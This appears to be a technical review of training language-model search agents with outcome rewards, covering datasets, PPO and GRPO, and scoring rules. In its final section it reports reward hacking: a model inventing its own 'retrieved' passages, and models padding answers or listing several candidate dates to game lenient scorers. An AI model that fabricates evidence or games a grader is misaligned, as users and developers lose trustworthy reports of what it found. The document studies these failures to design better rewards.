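# Reinforcement learning of search and evidence use with outcome rewards

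## Language models that search, and why they are trained by reinforcement

A search agent is a language model that can use a search engine. The model writes a query, a program runs the search and adds the results to the model's text, and the model then writes another query or an answer. Since March 2025, much of the open research on search agents has used the same training method. The model attempts a question several times with search available, a simple program grades each final answer, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a training score that depends only on the final answer.

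### What a model remembers

A language model learns most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, when developers adjust its weights, or parameters, to predict huge amounts of text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this stored knowledge parametric memory and listed its drawbacks. It is hard to extend or correct, answers drawn from it come without a source, and the model may produce fluent falsehoods. Parametric memory also contains nothing later than the training data.

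Parametric memory is also uneven. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Alex Mallen, Akari Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 14,000 questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and ranked by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Without search, GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. Larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly any better on obscure ones. On those 4,000 questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%. These figures are old, but the small models used in most search-agent research still do badly on these questions. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 14% of the same question set right without search, under a stricter scoring rule.

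A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. For example, it may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers both single steps correctly but the combined question wrongly. Press and colleagues described the gap in GPT-3 in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) repeats the test with prompts that go straight from input to output and finds the gap in newer models too, including Llama 3.

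### One search, then an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the model something to read. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. For each question *x*, a retriever (the program that returns passages from a document collection for a query) compared a numerical representation of the question with one of every passage *z*, and passed the closest few to a language model that wrote the answer *y*. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over those passages:

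p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the language model writes this answer after reading the passage. With a language model of 400 million parameters, the system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, a standard test set, while a model with 11 billion parameters and no documents scored 34.5%.

In those experiments, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right. Some of these answers may have come from indirect clues in the passages, and some must have come from memory. So a correct answer after a search is weak evidence that the search supplied it.

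Standard RAG searches once, using the question itself as the query. That works when the question names the thing whose page holds the answer. It works badly for questions such as which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, which comes from the *HotpotQA* test set (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). The page on this college basketball tournament names the player, Buddy Hield, and Hield's own page names his team, the Sacramento Kings in the 2018 data. A search on the question's wording may well find the tournament page, but the question names neither Hield nor his team, so nothing in it points to his page. The system has to read the result of the first search before it can write the second query.

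A multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more documents. Yang and colleagues call the missing middle term, here Hield, the bridge entity. They tested one reading model under two conditions. In the first, they gave it ten paragraphs per question, including the two it needed. In the second, they gave it the ten paragraphs returned by a word-matching search of all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell from 43.4% to 19.8% on bridge questions, but only from 48.6% to 43.9% on comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Comparison questions also need two documents, but the question names both subjects, so a single search can find both. A single search works poorly for bridge questions because the first document has to be read before it is clear what to search for next.

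### The loop

A search agent reads the results of one search before writing the next query. In Search-R1, the prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, search as many times as needed, and answer once it needs no more information. The model writes each query between two set markers. When the closing marker appears, a program pauses the model, runs the query, and appends the top three passages. The model then continues with everything so far in its context. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its action limit. If the model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserts a line saying that the action was wrong, and the model tries again.

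On the Hield question, a good run would search for the tournament's most valuable player, read Buddy Hield's name, reason that the team is still missing, search for Hield, and answer. The loop allows this sequence but doesn't force it. The same model could answer at once from memory, search five times for the same thing, or take a team name from the wrong page, so good searching has to come from something other than the loop.

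Before 2025, the search behavior of language models mostly came from instructions or examples. IRCoT and ReAct used written prompts to make a model alternate between reasoning and searching, while Toolformer and Self-RAG used supervised imitation, which trains a model on example texts that already contain the tool calls or retrieval decisions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that hand-written templates do not adapt to new kinds of question. Imitation is more flexible but needs many good example runs, which are expensive because a person or a stronger model has to write out each chain of thoughts and queries. The trained model then tends to copy the examples' way of breaking up a problem.

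### Learning from graded answers

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good searching. Three terms carry most of the idea. The *policy* is the model itself, considered as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, with all its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. The *reward* is a number that a scoring rule attaches to the rollout. Training samples a batch of rollouts and then changes the weights so that rollouts with better than expected rewards become more probable and the rest less so. (PPO and GRPO, the two most common algorithms, differ mainly in how they estimate what to expect.)

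Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the Hield question and four of them end in the correct answer, "Sacramento Kings". Training makes those four attempts more likely as a whole, including their queries, although nobody marked any query as good or bad. The hope is that, over enough questions, habits that tend to precede right answers will accumulate and other habits will fade. But a useless query in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a useful one.

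There is a technical reason for the choice as well. Neural networks normally learn by following derivatives from an error back to the weights. The RAG formula above allows this, because the retriever's weight on a passage varies smoothly with the parameters that encode the question. A search agent, by contrast, writes its query as words, and a search engine turns words into documents. A tiny change in a weight either leaves the words as they were or swaps one for another, so there is no slope to follow. Reinforcement learning gets around the break. In its simplest form, the direction in which to move the weights is the average over rollouts of

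r · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | everything before it)

where *r* is the reward, π is the policy, and the sum runs over the words or word fragments *y_t* that the model itself wrote. The reward enters only as a multiplier. The search engine supplies part of "everything before it", and the formula never asks for its derivative, so the engine can be any black box, including a commercial one.

The outcome reward solves the data problem. Training needs only a question, a reference answer and a reliable scoring rule, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*. Years of work on question answering had already produced hundreds of thousands of question-answer pairs that were free to use.

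Four groups combined reinforcement learning with search within two months, following OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning in mathematics and code. Search-R1, *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared in March 2025, and all three trained against a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In April, *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on live web search instead, arguing that a fixed collection lacks the noise and missing information of the real web. The amounts of data were modest, with about 8,100 questions for R1-Searcher, 19,938 for ReSearch and 80,000 for DeepResearcher. R1-Searcher does not rely on outcome rewards alone, because a short first stage of its training rewards the model for searching, whether or not the answer is right.

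### The test sets and the two scores

Nearly all this work reports results on some or all of seven collections of questions with short answers. Three of them consist mainly of questions that one document can settle:

- **Natural Questions (NQ)** contains real, anonymous questions to Google's search engine, for which, as *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes, crowd workers marked the answers on Wikipedia pages.
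- **TriviaQA**, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-answer pairs that trivia enthusiasts wrote.
- **PopQA** is the set of 14,000 Wikidata questions by Mallen and colleagues, many of them about obscure subjects.

The other four are multi-hop:

- **HotpotQA** has about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote while looking at two or more Wikipedia paragraphs.
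- **2WikiMultiHopQA** comes from Xanh Ho and colleagues, who generated its questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata with templates and logical rules, in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020).
- **MuSiQue**, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, chained together from single-step ones.
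- **Bamboogle** is a set of 125 hand-written two-step questions that, as Chen and colleagues describe it, a popular search engine could not answer.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because multi-hop questions often have shortcuts. They give an example from HotpotQA that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the accompanying paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. They argue that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *k* steps right with probability at most *p^k*. If it can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, skipping them is more likely to succeed whenever *r* exceeds *p^k*. For four steps at *p* = 0.7, that threshold is only 0.24. They therefore kept a pair of steps only if a strong trained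 model failed on the second step after they deleted the first step's answer from it.

The two most common scores are exact match (EM) and token F1. EM is 1 if the answer equals the reference after minor clean-ups such as lower-casing and removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 measures word overlap, as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. If the reference is "Sacramento Kings", the answer "Kings" scores 0 on EM and 2/3 on F1, and "the Sacramento Kings of the NBA" scores 0 and 1/2. Some papers instead have another language model judge correctness, which can give very different results. One version of ReSearch scored 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% by such a judge, for the same answers. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scoring method.

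The comparison is cleaner within one paper. Jin and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model family on all seven datasets, with the same retriever and 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives EM in per cent.

| Test set | No search | One search (RAG) | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 13.4 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
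| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 23.5 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
| Average | 18.1 | 30.4 | 43.1 |

One search nearly triples the score on PopQA, where the problem is a missing fact, but does slightly worse than no search on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The trained agent gains 13 points or more over one search on every multi-hop set, and 5 to 7 points on TriviaQA and PopQA. This is roughly what one would expect if the agent had learned to search in steps, but the table is not enough to establish that. The same kind of training without a search engine raised the average from 18.1% to 27.6%, so part of the improvement did not come from retrieval. The agent also trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, so those two rows are the least demanding test. On MuSiQue, the set with the fewest shortcuts, it still gets four in five questions wrong.

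These scores don't measure how the model reached its answers. Some of the datasets do include information about the steps or evidence behind an answer. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers mark the sentences that support each HotpotQA answer, and MuSiQue includes its intermediate questions and their answers. Search-R1 uses none of this in its reward, which is the exact-match score of the final answer, with no term for queries, documents or reasoning. A model gets 1 whether it finds Hield's page and reads off the team, ignores its search results and remembers the team, or makes a lucky guess. Jin and colleagues wrote at the outset that it was unclear whether so simple a reward could teach "meaningful and consistent search behaviors". Their scores show that it can teach a model to answer more questions correctly, but not what the model learns about evidence.

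## The training loop, step by step

Search-R1 is the simplest complete example of this kind of training, and many later search agents use it as their baseline. Jin and colleagues trained it for 500 steps on a machine with eight GPUs. In each step, they ran a batch of rollouts and then made a small change to the weights.

### The prompt and the rollout

Every rollout starts from the same prompt of about a hundred words, with the question at the end. The prompt defines pairs of markers that separate reasoning, search queries, retrieved passages and the final answer. The model writes most of these markers itself, and the search program adds the pair around the passages. Beyond the format, the prompt requires only that the model reason each time it gets new information. It doesn't tell the model to search, to split up the question or to check its work. Jin and colleagues kept the prompt minimal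 to see which habits the training itself produced.

A program then runs the search loop with a budget of four actions. In the algorithm as Jin and colleagues write it, a query, an answer and a piece of text that contains neither each use up one action. Although the prompt allows unlimited searches, a rollout that ends with an answer can therefore include at most three. A rollout that spends all four actions on searches or malformed text ends without an answer and scores 0.

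One rollout published by Jin and colleagues uses the whole budget. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. A model trained without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The search agent looked up the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and found "McComb, Mississippi". Before giving this answer, it made a third search, for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues describe the extra search as self-verification, but it looks more like confusion, because the model had just written that it still needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is.

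### What the training maximises

Training looks for weights that make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here *x* is a question, *y* is a whole rollout including the passages, *r* is the exact-match reward, and E is the average over questions and rollouts. π_θ is the model with its current weights θ, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the same model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the current model's rollouts. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

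The KL term keeps training stable by penalizing the model for drifting far from its starting point, and the constant β scales that penalty. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty light, since the divergence would have to reach 1,000 to cancel out the reward for one correct answer.

### PPO: a learned estimate of what to expect

The simplest rule for updating the model's weights scales the contribution of each token (word or word fragment) by the rollout's reward, so a correct answer to an easy question counts as much as a correct answer to a hard one. PPO and GRPO replace the reward with an *advantage*, which measures how much better the result was than expected.

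PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, takes its expectation from a second neural network, the critic, which reads a rollout up to some point and predicts the final reward. It maximises

J_PPO(θ) = E[ (1 / Σ_t I(y_t)) · Σ_t I(y_t) · min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ) ]

with these symbols:

- y_t is the token at position *t* of the rollout.
- I(y_t) is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if the search engine supplied it.
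- ρ_t is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, given the question and all the text before the token.
- A_t is the advantage at that position.
- ε, set to 0.2, limits how much one batch can change the model, and "clip" forces ρ_t into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing because the clipped ratio stays at 1.2. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping only removes gains, and the full penalty still applies if an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction.

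Jin and colleagues compute the advantage with a standard method, generalised advantage estimation, and set both of its parameters to 1. When the only reward comes at the end, this reduces to

A_t = r − V(x, y_<t)

where V is the critic's prediction from the question and the text before position *t*. Take the question about Buddy Hield's team. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 at the start and 0.9 once the passages name the Sacramento Kings. In a correct rollout, the first query then has an advantage of 0.75, and anything the model writes after finding the team has 0.1. PPO can therefore give a needless late search less credit than a useful early one, provided that the critic is accurate. By this formula, though, the needless search still gets some credit.

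### GRPO: four rollouts on one question

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has no critic. The model attempts each question *G* times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of rollout *i*, as Chen and colleagues write it for ReSearch, is

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group's *G* rewards. The objective is

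J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1 / Σ_t I(y_i,t)) · Σ_t I(y_i,t) · min( ρ_i,t Â_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_i ) − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) ]

The clipped part is the same as in PPO, with an extra index for the rollout. The KL penalty is in the objective, whereas PPO applies it through the reward. The important change is that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so Â_i has no index *t*.

Here is an invented group of four rollouts on the Hield question. (Search-R1 used five per question.)

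| Rollout | What the model did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched for the tournament's most valuable player, then for Hield | Sacramento Kings | 1 | +1 |
| B | Made the same two searches, with one about the Diamond Head volcano in between | Sacramento Kings | 1 | +1 |
| C | Made the same two searches as A, then picked Hield's college team | Oklahoma Sooners | 0 | −1 |
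| D | Guessed without searching | Golden State Warriors | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the normalized reward is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The update pushes up every token the model wrote in B by the same amount, including the query about the volcano. In C, it pushes down two good queries along with the only mistake, the wrong choice of team.

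Some of these effects average out. A and C contain the same queries, so the pushes on those queries roughly cancel, and the update mostly affects the parts where the rollouts differ. Useless queries also appear in failed rollouts, so much of their undeserved credit should shrink away over many questions. A weak pressure against them remains, because a rollout that wastes one of its four actions is slightly more likely to fail. The reward does not otherwise penalize searching.

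The size of the push a rollout gets depends on how the rest of its group did. If all the rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) point out in *Search-E1*. The same is true if they all fail. If one rollout in a group of five succeeds, it gets +2 and the other four get −0.5 each. A single lucky guess on a hard question can therefore get twice the push of either success in the table.

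Sharing one advantage across a whole rollout is a flaw, and several later methods try to fix it by giving each search its own credit. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the plain outcome reward, using the same GRPO code and training questions. GiGPO compares steps from different rollouts that had reached a similar point. IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO branches rollouts midway and compares the branches. These methods did not reliably improve the answers. The plain outcome reward had the highest average score in three of five combinations of model and query format, and GiGPO and Tree-GRPO led in one each. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, IGPO scored 29.7%, against 45.5% for the outcome reward.

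### Leaving the retrieved text out of the update

Most of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine. In the successful rollouts that Liang and colleagues selected for reuse in training, the queries averaged 41 tokens, and the queries together with their passages averaged 1,183. If the update treated all tokens alike, it would mostly train the model to be more or less likely to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages, depending on whether the rollout succeeded.

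Retrieved-token masking prevents this. The factor I(y_t) drops the search engine's tokens from the sum, and Jin and colleagues also drop them from the KL term in GRPO. The retrieved passages stay in the model's context, so they still affect the probability of everything it writes afterwards. Chen and colleagues mask retrieved text in ReSearch too.

Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking. Its average exact match over the seven test sets was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without, and masking helped on every set, by 6 to 13 points. With 3 billion parameters, the averages were 30.3% and 26.2%. The masked 3B model did slightly worse on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, but the Bamboogle difference was only two questions. Even without masking, the 7B agent beat ordinary retrieval with one search, which scored 30.4%, but masking accounted for about two-thirds of the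 masked agent's lead over that baseline.

### What the trained model scored

The training set had about 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. E5, a neural network, retrieved passages from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia by matching numerical representations of queries and passages, as the original RAG system did. Jin and colleagues used three passages per query, which scored higher in a separate test than one (37.5%) or five (40.0%). They suggest that one passage too often misses the needed fact, and that five bring in enough irrelevant text to make the model less likely to use what it retrieves.

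The table gives the average exact match (%) over the seven test sets for three sizes of Qwen2.5. "Base" models have only had pre-training, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions. The Search-R1 columns use PPO.

| Parameters | No search | One search (RAG) | Reinforcement learning without search | Search-R1, base | Search-R1, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
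| 7 billion | 18.1 | 30.4 | 27.6 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| 14 billion | 22.7 | 28.1 | 35.7 | 47.9 | 43.3 |

The agent's lead over a single search is 12.7 points at 7B, but only 5.5 points at 3B, even for the better of the two versions. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. When they repeated the training at 3B, the model settled on exactly one search per question, simple or multi-hop, with every algorithm they tried, so it couldn't use the first result to write a second query. Jin and colleagues' scores fit this explanation. On Bamboogle's two-step questions, their 3B base agent got 8.8%, while the same model trained without a search engine got 22.4%.

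Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at learning to search. The improvement from 3B to 7B supports this, but the results at 14B are less clear. The search-trained model's lead over the one-search baseline grows to almost 20 points at 14B, partly because the baseline gets worse. Its lead over reinforcement learning without search shrinks from 15.5 points at 7B to 12.2 at 14B, since the larger model answers more from memory.

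When Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the published scores with the same data, retriever, prompt and algorithm, they got 40.3% at 7B, 2.8 points below the original. Liang and colleagues trained their own 3B model with three random seeds, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points. Differences of a point or so between methods therefore mean little unless someone has repeated the runs.

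### PPO against GRPO

Jin and colleagues trained four models with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO scored about one point higher on the two 3B models and the 7B instruct model. On the 7B base model, which produced Search-R1's headline result, GRPO scored 35.0%, eight points below PPO. GRPO learned faster because PPO's critic needs time to become useful, but GRPO's reward collapsed after many steps. When a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to the last stable checkpoint.

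Larger groups made GRPO faster but less stable. The 7B base model scored 35.0% with five rollouts per question, 36.3% with three, and 41.0% with one. Jin and colleagues note that with a group of one, GRPO becomes REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that weights each rollout by its own reward. (The formula for Â_i can't be used here because it gives 0/0 for a single rollout.) Xu and colleagues also found REINFORCE competitive. With a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning, it scored 43.7% at 7B, against 43.3% for GRPO and 42.2% for PPO. They too saw frequent collapses with GRPO, but none with REINFORCE or PPO.

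Formatting was part of the trouble with the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A query without the right markers never reaches the search engine. A follow-up by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a small reward for keeping to the format. The 7B base model's score rose from 35.0% to 42.0% with GRPO but hardly changed with PPO, from 43.1% to 43.4%.

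There is no agreed explanation for the collapses. Zhao and colleagues summarise several from other groups. One is that successful and failed rollouts contain largely the same searches, as A and C do above, so making the failed rollouts less likely can also make correct behaviour less likely. Another is that the model's output turns into a fixed template unrelated to the question. A third is an imbalance between positive and negative advantages when a whole rollout shares one value.

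### What changes during training

In the first 100 steps of Search-R1's training, the 7B base model's rollouts became much shorter as the model dropped filler words, and the reward rose only a little. After that, rollout length, reward and the number of valid searches all rose together. The measured length includes retrieved passages, which account for much of the later growth, so that growth isn't evidence of longer reasoning.

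Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions and measured the length of only the text that the model wrote itself. This length generally grew during training, and the number of searches grew throughout. In the 32-billion-parameter models, though, the length fell for about the first 20 steps and began to grow again only after about step 60. Chen and colleagues think that these models began by writing long answers from memory and then learned to search instead.

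More searches do not mean that the agent has learned when to search. Xu and colleagues counted the searches of their 7B agents after training:

| Algorithm | Searches, single-step questions | Searches, multi-hop questions | Exact match, all seven sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.96 | 1.98 | 42.2 |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 1.84 | 43.3 |
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 1.68 | 43.7 |

The PPO agent searched about twice for every question, whether simple or multi-hop. The other two searched once for simple questions and more often for multi-hop ones, with no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's critic, which has to predict a reward that arrives only at the end of a long rollout. If its predictions are poor, the advantage cannot distinguish a needless search from a useful one.

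Training can also reinforce behavior that has nothing to do with searching. Xu and colleagues found that when the prompt required reasoning before every action, the model sometimes began to produce many reasoning markers with little or no text between them, and training then collapsed. In the ten steps before one such collapse, the number of markers in a rollout had a correlation of 0.43 with its reward, compared with about zero in a stable run. Because the update reinforces everything in a successful rollout, a chance association like this could strengthen itself. Removing the reasoning requirement from the prompt avoided the problem and raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 42.2% at 7B and from 28.9% to 29.7% at 3B. The improvement in stability is more convincing than the gains in accuracy, which are small compared with the differences between runs.

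### Search-R1 beside later agents

Later papers report different scores for Search-R1, which can make their own gains over it look larger or smaller. Liang and colleagues traced four scores for the 7B model (43.1%, 40.8%, 39.6% and 35.0%) to different combinations of algorithm and starting model. The 40.8% comes from another group's paper.

Liang and colleagues' own agent, Search-E1, scores 48.2% at 7B and 44.0% at 3B, which is 5 and 10 points above the best published Search-R1 results at those sizes. Both agents use the same model family, retriever and copy of Wikipedia. Search-E1 alternates GRPO with a kind of self-teaching. A frozen copy of the model is given the queries from one of the model's own successful rollouts as a hint, and the model learns to match the copy's word probabilities without being given the hint itself. The reward is still exact match on the final answer.

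About three-quarters of the 3B model's gain over Search-R1 came from a better run of ordinary GRPO, before the self-teaching began. After the first 200 steps of GRPO, Liang and colleagues' 3B instruct model scored 41.5%, against 33.6% for Search-R1 with the same algorithm and reward. At 7B, they retrained three agents under one setup, with three seeds each. Search-E1 scored 48.1%, IG-Search, which rewards each search for the information it adds, scored 47.8%, and GiGPO scored 47.1%, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Liang and colleagues do not claim that the ranking is statistically significant.

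Using a larger model helps about as much as using the newer methods. In the follow-up study by Search-R1's developers, a 14B base model trained with GRPO and the format reward reached 49.1%. MuSiQue remains the hardest of the seven datasets. The 7B Search-E1 model scores 23.6% on it, four percentage points more than Search-R1.

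## What the answer reward pays for

In Search-R1, the reward *r* in the training formulas is the exact-match score of the final answer. Other groups define *r* differently, which changes what the model learns. A scoring rule that works well enough in a test can fail in training, because training reinforces anything that scores well. In this failure, usually called reward hacking, the score rises while the model gets no better at the task.

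### Four ways to score an answer

One of the Bamboogle questions that Song and colleagues gave to R1-Searcher asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The reference answer is "20 June 1837", the date of William IV's death. Search-agent papers mainly score answers by exact match (EM), token F1, cover match or a model judge. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) specifies that when a question has several accepted references, matching any one of them is enough for EM. Cover match is more lenient and gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. A model judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

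The table scores five invented answers. The last column gives the verdict that a careful judge should reach.

| Answer | EM | Cover match | Token F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| William IV died on 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| June 20, 1837 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 June 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 29 January 1820 or 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

EM rejects two correct answers because of their wording. F1 gives the wrong year a higher score than the correct full sentence. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to both rules for these reasons in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*.

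The last row matters most for training. If a model gives each of the two dates a probability of one half, naming one date earns 0.5 on average under all four rules. Naming both earns 0 under EM, 0.6 under F1 and 1 under cover match. So cover match strongly rewards hedging, and F1 rewards it slightly.

No single rule for scoring answers has become standard. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) still trained its search agents on Search-R1's exact-match reward, while *SearchGym* (2026) trained on token F1 and tested with a model judge.

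### R1-Searcher's two stages

R1-Searcher begins training on 350 questions without rewarding correct answers. A rollout earns 0.5 if it contains at least one search and another 0.5 if its format is correct. The format is correct if the reasoning, queries and answer are inside the proper markers, the answer is short, no text is garbled, and the model has not written any "retrieved" documents itself.

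The second stage uses 8,148 questions and drops the reward for searching. The reward is now the token F1 of the answer, minus 2 if the format is wrong. A perfect answer in the wrong format therefore scores −1, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.

Song and colleagues tightened these format rules as they found new problems during training. They describe four.

In some rollouts, the model invented search results. It wrote the markers that normally surround retrieved passages and filled in the passages itself, without sending a query. An invented page that leads to the right answer earns the same answer reward as a real one, so the fix was to count such a rollout as badly formatted.

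When Song and colleagues left out the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B stopped searching and answered every question directly. This is probably because training can only strengthen behavior that occurs, and a model that rarely searches produces few successful searches to reinforce. The first stage fixes this by making searching common before training starts to reward correct answers.

Using cover match as the reward led to long answers that buried the correct answer in irrelevant material. Format rules that allow only a short final answer discourage this, as does replacing cover match with F1, which drops with every superfluous word.

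Base models trained without a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, sometimes produced nonsense text late in training. Song and colleagues still set the KL weight to zero for their Qwen model and relied on the format penalty to prevent nonsense text. For their Llama model, they used a KL weight of 0.0001.

They do not report how often each problem occurred, or how much each fix contributed. Others have run into the padding problem too. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) first rewarded token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Their model began adding large amounts of irrelevant text. They then subtracted a penalty for length, and the model began to list several candidate answers instead.

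This is unsurprising because the penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, and it never exceeds 0.8. If the reference is a three-word date, a model could list eight different three-word dates without a penalty.

### Exact match or F1

Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model three times, each with a different answer reward. One reward was the F1 score itself. The other two, exact match (EM) and cover match, gave +1 for success and −1 for failure. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that contained the reference answer (cover match).

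| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

They conclude that EM is too strict for open-ended questions, but the details fit this explanation poorly. If strictness about wording were the problem, the EM-trained model should do badly on all three test sets, but on HotpotQA it is only three points behind. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scores 29.0% by both cover match and EM, and 30.0% by token F1. Its wrong answers there share almost no words with the references, so they are not correct answers worded differently, and something else seems to have gone wrong in that run.

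Search-R1 trained with an EM reward and reached 43.1% over seven test sets, probably in part because its training questions were easier than R1-Searcher's. R1-Searcher's second stage used only questions that a 7B model with search needed at least ten attempts to get right, and more than half of them took over twenty. An all-or-nothing reward is rarely positive on such questions. Search-R1 used the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA training sets, and an untrained model with a single search already gets about a third of the test questions from these two datasets right. Search-R1's prompt also asks for an answer without detailed explanation and shows an example, which helps the model produce short strings that can match.

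None of this explains why the loss in Song and colleagues' experiment appears on two test sets but not the third. The experiment also used only one random seed per reward, so a single bad run could account for much of the gap.

Xu and colleagues compared the two rewards using PPO, Search-R1's data and retriever, and a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning, and got the opposite result. At 7B, the EM-trained model scored 42.2% on exact match, against 39.1% for the F1-trained model. It also scored higher on token F1, the other model's training reward, at 49.6% against 47.1%.

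The F1 run was unstable. Its score dropped sharply several times, and each time the model had started to finish rollouts without giving an answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer hardly changed. Xu and colleagues point out that a missing answer gets the same 0 as a wrong one, so the reward doesn't push the model to answer. This explains how such a collapse can happen, but not why it happened under F1, because the same is true of EM. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more, since a wrong answer often shares a word with the reference and gets some reward.

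Subtracting 0.1 from the F1 reward if the rollout contained no search, and another 0.1 if it contained no answer, stopped the collapse and raised exact match to 42.9%. The lead over the exact-match reward is too small to mean much at 7B but is larger at 3B, 32.1% against 29.7%.

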